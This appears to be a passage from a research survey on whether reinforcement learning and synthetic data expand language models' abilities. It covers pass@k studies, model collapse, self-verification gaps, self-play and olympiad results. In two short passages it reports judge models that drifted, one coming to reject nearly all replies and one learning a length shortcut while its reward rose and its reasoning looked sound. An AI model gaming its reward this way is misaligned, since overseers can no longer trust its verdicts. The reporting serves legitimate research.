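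$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a signal in 99 percent of groups. A problem that it solves one time in a thousand gives a signal in 0.8 percent of groups, or about one in 125. Training therefore gets the least signal from problems just beyond the model's ability. Self-play in Go avoided this difficulty because every game had a winner to learn from.

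A model can still learn to solve a problem that at first gives no training signal. It uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier ones may raise its chance of solving a harder one. Developers can also give partial credit, such as for passing some of the unit tests.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models to use RL for reasoning on a large scale, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first open demonstration. It applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training the model on worked examples of reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model did very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained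 its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on some worked examples before RL.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model with openly released weights to match or surpass o1. Many groups then repeated the "zero" method on smaller models. These models were widely believed to be discovering new ways to reason, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies. Yue and colleagues tested that belief.

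### Giving the base model more tries

A score based on one try per problem cannot settle the question, because a base model might fail on its first try and succeed on its fiftieth. Yue and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per try, the expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

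A model with a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each try has about a 23 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many tries both get, but if RL only makes solutions the base model can already find more probable, the base model should catch up as the number of tries grows.

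For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion). They used six benchmarks, ranging from primary-school word problems to the AIME, to compare each base model with a version that another group had trained with GRPO. They also tested two RL models known for high AIME scores, two models trained to write code, and one trained on geometry problems with pictures. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompts and sampled both models in each pair at a temperature of 0.6.

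The RL models scored higher than their base models at $k = 1$ in every field, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. One of the models known for high AIME scores led its base model by nearly 30 points at $k = 1$ but fell behind as $k$ rose.

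The RL models also solved nearly the same problems as their base models. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 within the allowed tries, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including only one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues trained models themselves too, which let them follow the change over time. These are GRPO's results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, on 821 competition problems held out of training:

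| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some rare ones. The evidence for this loss is less consistent than the evidence that RL adds no new solutions. They trained the same base model with six RL algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries, with 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. RL raised the one-try score from 34.5 percent to about 75, but the base model's score at 256 tries left little room for improvement.

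Imitation did better than RL by this measure. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. This kind of training is called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model at every value of $k$, so it had gained abilities that the base model did not show in any practical number of tries. This is the reverse of the usual objection, in which imitation is the method that cannot add anything. But distillation only passes abilities from one model to another, and DeepSeek-R1 had developed those abilities through a mixture of human text and RL.

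### Lucky answers

With hundreds of tries, a model may get a problem right by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 0.001 chance of being right on each try. It would get 64 percent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries, the largest number in Yue and colleagues' pass@k curves. Language models don't guess so evenly, but *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns that many tries can produce accidental successes when there are few possible answers.

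Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning themselves for the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its tries. On the primary-school benchmark, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL model also answered 25 correctly, with at least one sound solution for 23. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six clear cases and the RL model for four of six.

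*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automated the same check, using a model with 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, an RL model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024, so the curves no longer crossed.

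Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma_r}$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. If a fifth of attempts use sound reasoning, and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 10 percent, the average advantage is about 1.5 for sound attempts and −0.4 for unsound ones. The argument fails on problems where a bad shortcut gives the right answer as often as a real solution does.

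Luck probably explains part of the base models' late success on the AIME. It is a poor explanation for the coding results, because a program has to pass every unit test and the base models still overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning carefully but covered only a few dozen problems, while Wen and colleagues covered far more but relied on a judge that can be wrong.

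### Longer training

Another reply is that the RL in these studies stopped too soon. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before the models began to explore. Liu's team also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

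In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined the project's second version and 19 other released RL models, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and any answer over the length limit scored zero. Yang divided the improvement on physics and mathematics problems into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from completing more answers within the limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is based on the gain on problems that the starting model finished all eight times and always got wrong. To cancel out much of the luck, Yang subtracted the same quantity calculated with the two models' roles reversed.

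Under tight token limits, finishing more answers accounted for 82 percent of the change. Yang selected problems on which the RL models had finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the RL models were right 68 percent of the time and the starting models 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80 percent. For the second version of ProRL, finishing more answers explained the whole gain in physics at the length used in its training. Models that already had enough tokens to finish became more reliable, by about 8 points on recent math contest problems. The gain from reach never exceeded 2.1 points. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and 3.5 percent of these successes held up.

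These results make it hard to treat a higher benchmark score as evidence of new knowledge, but they understate what RL could add to a weaker starting model. Almost all the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, and several had learned to do so by distillation. These models had also trained mainly on mathematics, with little physics.

Two other studies support a mixed answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 primary-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after RL, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 tries. It adds that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves, depending on the training data, the benchmark and the base model. When a model gets many tries (large $k$), its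 score depends heavily on problems it rarely solves, so RL can change the score a good deal by making a few rare solutions more or less common.

### When better steps add up to a new ability

Most hard problems take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and errors are independent. The whole solution succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1 percent. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 95 percent, that probability rises to $0.95^{10}$, about 60 percent. The model can then usually solve a problem it almost always failed before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

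Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the researcher allowed. At 0.1 percent per try, the base model would solve the problem within 256 tries a little under a quarter of the time. A researcher would record the ability as old in those cases and new in the rest, although the model was the same. With 5,000 tries, the ability would almost always count as old. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of tries, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They consider their test fair because their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number to run.

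In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four systems of algebra they had invented, with unfamiliar notation, which ruled out memorised solutions. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, a state is three letters, and combining two states adds their positions in the alphabet, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

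Before training, the models failed many of these chains in all 128 tries. After training, 22.6 percent of those chains were solvable, which Wang and colleagues defined as a success rate of at least one in eight. The average success rate on the newly solvable chains was about 60 percent. A model's success rate on a chain also correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, also found that RL could teach models to combine skills.

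A model that fails all 128 tries could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, so the base models may already have been able to produce some of these solutions occasionally. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes each of five steps 30 percent of the time and therefore completes all five 0.24 percent of the time. At that rate, a base model would probably fail all 128 tries but would have about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. They accept that RL may have taught the models no new knowledge, but argue that composing operations reliably is still a new capability. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models lose some single operations they had already mastered.

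The dispute matters little in practice when the chain of steps is long enough. If each of a hundred steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about once in $10^{30}$ tries, which is more than anyone could ever run. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 170 tries, often enough for RL to find a success and begin reinforcing it. One round of sharpening can therefore let RL learn from problems that gave no signal before. Real errors are not independent, and a model may notice and correct some of them, but the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

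### Steps that the model lacks

If a model never produces a step that the solution requires, practice on other steps does not help. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) show this in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* with Q, a programming language for financial databases that seldom appears in public code. They began with a 7-billion-weight model that was already trained on a good deal of Q but could barely write it. They tried both ordinary GRPO and a version that added two solved examples to half of the training prompts at first and to none by the end. The test prompts included no examples.

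| Method | Valid Q code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Starting model with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples during training | 80.9% | 26.3% |

On its own, GRPO taught the model to write valid code, partly because it gave credit for each unit test passed, but the model still solved few problems. The examples had almost no effect without RL. Combining the examples with GRPO worked much better, presumably because the examples led to the first successes, which RL could then reinforce.

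The curriculum study by Cai and colleagues reports the largest gain at high $k$. They first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the original model trained on those solutions before each of three rounds of GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the curriculum models solved 226.

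Because the student learned from a teacher's worked solutions, the gain does not show that RL alone can expand a model's ability. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions adds abilities, and Cai and colleagues do not report how the students would have done with the teacher's solutions but without RL. The number of solutions was small, however, so even a little outside help seems to have a large effect.

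There are also reasons to doubt the scores. One starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on its first try, whereas smaller models of this kind in Yang's study were right on 85 to 91 percent of the answers they finished. Cai and colleagues may have cut off or misread many of the model's answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from the model finishing its answers better. Their paper also gives two one-try scores, 63.9 and 46.1 percent, for the same trained model on the same benchmark.

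### The base model's limit and the human limit

Yue and colleagues call a trained model "bounded" by its base model when it solves few problems that the base model could not solve in hundreds of tries. They did not compare either model with people, and the base model's limit can be above or below human ability. Agashe and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that, before RL, could spell a random word backwards only 4 percent of the time. Training it with GRPO raised this to 51 percent, which is still worse than most literate adults could do.

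The limit could also lie above human ability. Suppose a base model writes a valid proof of an unsolved conjecture once in 1,000 tries, and RL raises this to one try in two. In the test with 1,024 tries, the base model would probably also produce a proof, yet the trained model would have proved something no human had. As earlier sections described, a model trained by imitation can outperform its sources, so the base model's limit is not necessarily the limit of the people who wrote its data.

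Reliability also matters when comparing models with people, who do not get 256 tries in an exam or a court case. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 tries is useful only if something can pick out the right answer, and outside mathematics and code there is often no verifier to do it. A model that RL has only sharpened may therefore outperform an expert who knows every step but makes more mistakes. This defeats the target version of the objection for the finished model, whose one-try score no longer has to match the average of its sources.

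These experiments leave the information version untouched, because every problem was one that people had already solved or could generate with a program.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from short training runs and from models with 32 billion weights or fewer. In Yue and colleagues' own runs, a model practised on 2,000 problems for at most 450 steps. The Google DeepMind report on superintelligence noted that the largest AI companies now spend a far greater share of their computing power on the later stages of training. These companies also train models to use tools over many turns, whereas the models in these studies wrote a single answer and received a single score. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might need interaction with an environment to find something new.

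In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group and Renmin University of China applied RL to a much larger base model, with a trillion weights, and gave it no human-written reasoning to copy. They report an early "discovery" phase, in which the model learned to solve a wider range of problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it improved within that range. They suggest that each side of the debate had described part of this process. The model also began to check its work and try several approaches to a problem, although nobody had trained it on examples of either.

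The early widening differs from the steady decline at 256 tries that Yue and colleagues found in their smaller model. It may still partly reflect a change in how the model writes its answers, because Tang and colleagues say their base model rarely wrote out step-by-step solutions, and a model that starts to do so will solve more problems with knowledge it already had. They describe the discovery phase as unlocking dormant pathways. The trillion-weight model also learned from fewer attempts and reached higher scores than a version with 104 billion weights, so the results of RL depended on the base model.

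Researchers cannot infer from one large model how RL behaves in the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Repeating the comparison would require thousands of samples from each system's base model, and these companies do not release the base models behind their leading systems. Outsiders can measure what the finished systems do, but not how much of it the base models could already do in 1,000 tries.

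## Experiments on training with model-generated data

In RLVR, a language model learns from solutions it wrote, but people usually supply the problems and a verifier checks the answers. Developers also train models on synthetic data that no verifier has checked, and in self-play a model may write the problems too. If such data could keep improving a model, the limited supply of human text would matter much less. The information version of the objection implies that it can't, because on this view a model can only write down what it has already learned.

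### A loop with nothing coming in

Suppose a model is given the records of ten patients who took a new drug, seven of whom recovered. It then generates a million imaginary records in which 70 percent of patients recover. A second model trained on these may assign high confidence to that figure, but its evidence still comes from ten people, and the true recovery rate could easily be 50 percent.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the data-processing inequality to make this argument exact. In words, a model that trains only on its own output cannot gain information about the world from one round to the next:

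$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

Here $X$ is what the model is meant to learn about, and $Z_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At best the model keeps the information it had about $X$, but in practice it usually loses some because each round draws a finite sample and fits it imperfectly.

The bound changes if a signal $S$ from outside helps to decide which outputs the model learns from:

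$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The added term is the information about $X$ that the signal provides and the model did not already contain. The signal could come from a verifier, an environment such as a laboratory, or people who publish only the outputs they find useful. Random sampling does not provide this signal, because it produces varied answers but no information about which are right. Li and colleagues describe successful training as exploring and then selecting, which requires both varied answers and a signal.

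A yes-or-no verdict on an answer carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only if the model is right half the time. If the model is right once in a thousand tries, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits. This helps explain why a model learns so slowly through RL from problems it almost never solves.

### What computation can add

The inequality seems to prove too much. AlphaZero learned chess from a short program containing the rules and a learning algorithm, so in the inequality's sense, its weights hold almost no information beyond that program. Likewise, a proof checker's verdicts would give no new information to anyone with unlimited computing power, who could work them all out in advance.

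Real learners have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted and decrypted versions carry equal information about the message's topic. But a person can use only the decrypted version, so decryption makes the data useful without adding any facts.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from data produced by computation alone. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models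 soon had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, the results looked random and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with more training compute, because the patterns were complex but partly predictable.

The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so generating more data doesn't guarantee that it contains anything worth learning. Finzi and colleagues also caution that they measure how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not it helps with any other task. Still, the experiment weakens the information version considerably. A model can learn consequences of known rules from synthetic data that it could not have worked out when it needed them, although it can't learn the result of a measurement no one has made.

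### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about synthetic data in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the collection, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained a new copy of OPT-125m on that collection, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for several generations.

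Later models got worse when they trained on none of the original text. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by that much, since the first model started at 34. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors the first model would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

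Rare material disappears first. If one passage in a million mentions a certain village, and each generation of model produces a million passages, there is a 37 percent chance that the first artificial collection does not mention the village, and a model that learns only from that collection cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with a fixed sample size, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one outcome. However, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated the speed of this loss for simple distributions and found that it is slow when samples are large. The loss was probably faster in the Wikipedia experiment, which generated text by searching for highly probable continuations and so left out unusual ones from the start.

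Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the existing internet each time a new model comes out. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as much text as the original set contained, and the next model trained either on this new text alone or on everything so far. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better:

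| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, new text added | Fourth model, new text replaces old | Tenth model, new text replaces old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

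A loss of 1.82 is a perplexity of about 6, and a loss of 9.85 is about 19,000. So low temperature, which lets a model that imitates weak chess players avoid their blunders, does severe damage when the output becomes the next model's only training data. The amount of text does not explain the difference between adding synthetic data to the earlier data and replacing the earlier data with it. When the small GPT-2 trained on purely synthetic sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones, its loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth model.

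Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If the first model's error is 1 unit and each round replaces the data, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ units. If the data accumulate, it is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

After ten rounds, the errors are 10 and about 1.55. Each round's noise matters less than the previous round's because it makes up a smaller share of the data.

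This reply shows that synthetic data need not do much harm, but not that models learn anything from it. The slight fall in loss when text accumulated may only reflect longer training. In a run on a fifth of the stories, the loss was 2.56 after one pass over the original text and 2.28 for the fourth model, which also trained on three synthetic sets. Three passes over the original text alone lowered it to 1.99. In a related experiment, the images slowly got worse even when data accumulated. TinyStories is also an odd choice of "real" data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it.

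Later work has mostly kept the distinction between adding model-generated data to the original data and replacing the original data with it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies had found that error stayed bounded when developers kept the original data. Li and colleagues (2026) treat collapse as the expected result of a closed loop and describe a new case. They had a model judge whether chatbot replies met requirements that it inferred from the conversation, then trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each criticism looked reasonable on its own, so reading the verdicts would not have revealed the problem.

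### Generate, check, keep, retrain

Most of the useful synthetic data is filtered. In filtered self-training, a model writes many answers to each question and a checker scores them. The developers discard the low-scoring answers, train the model on the rest by next-token prediction, and repeat the process with the improved model. RLVR differs mainly in that it also makes the rejected answers less probable.

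Suppose that a model is right 40 percent of the time, and its checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.36}{0.54} \approx 0.67$$

A model that learns to reproduce the accepted answers will be right about 67 percent of the time, even though the checker makes many mistakes. If the checker's mistakes were independent from one round to the next, a second round would raise this to 86 percent and a third to 95 percent.

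Mistakes are seldom that random. Suppose instead that the checker accepts all right answers but also always accepts the same half of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest. The first round raises the model from 40 to 57 percent correct. The second round changes nothing, because the checker accepts all the remaining errors.

### The generation-verification gap

When the model is its own checker, everything depends on whether it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement from filtering:

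$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

Here $J$ is the average score, $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the model that checks them. In the first example above, the gap is 27 points. Song's team measured this gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They sampled 128 answers to each question and usually had the same model check its own answers.

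Larger models tended to have a gap on school and competition mathematics, while the smallest mostly had none. With suitable checking methods, the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute after adjusting for how much room each model had to improve. The gains were often small. In one comparison using the largest Qwen2 model, each of three checking methods alone added 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three added 3.65.

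On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero. The same model answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that has never learned who won a race cannot check an answer about it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles filtering did not help the Qwen2 models with 7 billion weights or fewer. It raised the 72-billion-weight model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

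They then repeated the whole cycle on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The models became more likely to find a correct answer within a few tries but less likely to find one within many tries, probably because the checker rejected correct answers that were unusual. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning.

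Later work qualifies the near-zero result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it unprompted. More training usually closed this gap, though it persisted in one small model. The gap reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because they forgot how to produce an answer sooner than how to recognise it. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct.

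GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed similar gaps on real facts with moderate web coverage, such as older basketball scores. This may be compatible with the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked the models to judge a correct or incorrect answer they were given, whereas the earlier study filtered only answers that the models had produced. Such a filter cannot select a correct answer that the model never produces, even if the model would recognise it.

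Other checks also have limits. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used agreement among a model's answers as the check and found a positive gap on three of its test sets. This is majority voting, so it fails when most of the answers share a mistake. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a case in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at judging which ones were correct, so the gap was negative. The paper also found that model-written checks reject too many correct alternatives, so a filter built on them would favour conventional solutions.

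### Models that set their own problems

Filtered self-training still needs a supply of questions. In 2025, several groups had language models write their own, hoping to repeat the success of self-play in Go. In Absolute Zero, a single model invents small programming problems and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. SPIRAL, from the same year, has a language model play simple two-player games against itself, and the rules determine who wins.

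R-Zero uses two copies of the same language model, a Challenger and a Solver. As *SPADE* (2026) describes it, RL rewards the Challenger for writing problems that the Solver answers inconsistently. Inconsistent answers suggest that a problem is neither too easy nor too hard, so the problems should get harder as the Solver improves. Two separate copies did better than one model playing both roles, but progress levelled off after a few rounds. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer every time, the Challenger isn't rewarded for posing that problem again, and there is no outside result, such as a lost game of Go, to expose the mistake.

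*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems that the model writes itself, selected by measured difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training set includes only those it solves in some attempts but not all. This avoids wasting effort on problems that provide no training signal, but it also excludes any problem the model never solves, however valuable its solution would be.

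These systems have "zero" in their names or descriptions because they use no human-written problems in RL. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, they still depend on human data, because they begin with models that have already learned language, programming and mathematics from it. A Challenger can write sensible problems only because it was trained on so many.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero for text. It trains two models without any human text or other natural data. One learns to write programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict the sequences these programs print. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for sequences at the edge of what the second can predict. The second model's loss on several natural datasets still fell predictably as computing power increased. That model also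 learned to pick up new patterns from its input, and recognisable mathematical sequences appeared during training.

Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept. It is striking because the researchers increased only computation. But a lower loss on natural data may come from very general patterns that programs and ordinary text share, such as repetition and nesting. A model could not learn from any amount of this training that Australia's capital is called Canberra, because people chose that name and it can't be derived from a rule.

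### Sutton and Javed's objection

Richard Sutton and David Silver have argued that AI should learn mainly from experience. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at a company called Oak Lab. Sutton's reason is that the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. A simulator will leave out the wear in a robot's motors, and it can't reproduce what goes on in another person's mind.

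Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, developers would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like. The interviewer answered that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers keep correcting the simulator whenever it differs from real driving, and asked why the system couldn't do that itself. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, provided the agents build the simulators from their own experience and can correct them.

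The evidence supports much of this where the task depends on facts about the physical world or other people. The inequality rules out learning those facts from a closed loop, and the judge that came to reject everything shows how a model can drift without correction. Li and colleagues also think the main bottleneck is the supply of reliable checks, which people still mostly provide.

The objection is much weaker in mathematics and games. A simulated Go board leaves nothing out, because the rules fully define the game. Writing a proof checker also takes far less expertise than finding the proofs it will accept, so human expertise does not limit the results in the way Javed suggests. Self-play partly answers his point about choosing data too, since a Challenger selects problems based on the Solver's performance. But people still design the reward, and R-Zero plateaued early, so it does not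 show that the process can run for long without them.

### When synthetic data raises the ceiling

Training a model on its own filtered answers mostly makes its occasional successes more frequent, and distillation only passes on what a stronger model could already do. Both methods are useful to developers, but neither shows that models as a group can go beyond what they learned from people.

Synthetic data has a better chance of raising that limit when the model's answers can be checked exactly and it keeps getting new problems it has a chance of solving. The clearest case so far is AlphaProof, which got better at hard Olympiad problems by training on machine-written variants of them. Its proofs of those variants followed from axioms that people had written down, but no person had to find the proofs first.

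The check does not have to be perfect. Li and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 replies against lists of requirements 16 times each, and all 16 verdicts matched on only 24 percent of the replies. Training with this judge still worked well, because random errors, unlike consistent ones, tend to cancel out over many examples. Consistent errors appeared in another of their experiments, where the correct solutions in a judge's training data all came from one family of models and the incorrect ones from another that wrote more tersely. The judge learned to tell long answers from short ones, while its reward kept rising and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Its accuracy began to improve again only after the researchers balanced the sources.

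## Contests and benchmarks against human experts

Commercial language models combine most of the methods described so far, so contests measure their combined effect and cannot isolate that of imitation. But a win shows that a system initially trained on human text has surpassed the people it competed against.

### What makes a comparison fair

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the model does. Many systems write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to letting several students work separately and hand in only their best solution. A student with an even chance of solving each of six problems will solve three on average. Four such students who can always recognise a correct solution will together solve about 5.6 on average.

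*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a small specialised model scored 291 points on the 2025 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3. The same model scored 468 when it used a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions.

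Time limits restrict people more than machines. A company can run a thousand copies of a model for five hours, which is as much work as one copy could do in seven months. A fair comparison therefore has to consider computing costs as well as time, but organisers may be unable to check those costs. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The Sizzle also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning against simple comparisons between models and contestants when the competing teams choose their own test methods.

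A model that can run code or search the web has help that human contestants may lack. If a test question was in the training data, the model may simply remember the answer. New contest problems largely avoid this contamination. The significance of a win also depends on whether the human contestants are school students or professionals.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are under 20 and have two 4.5-hour sessions to write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof and its partner system reached the silver-medal standard, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard. It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal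 standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The model explored several solutions in parallel. Google had given it extra reinforcement learning, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints on approaching IMO questions.

OpenAI announced the same score but had three former medallists do the grading, as TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports. Neither system matched the five students who got full marks that year.

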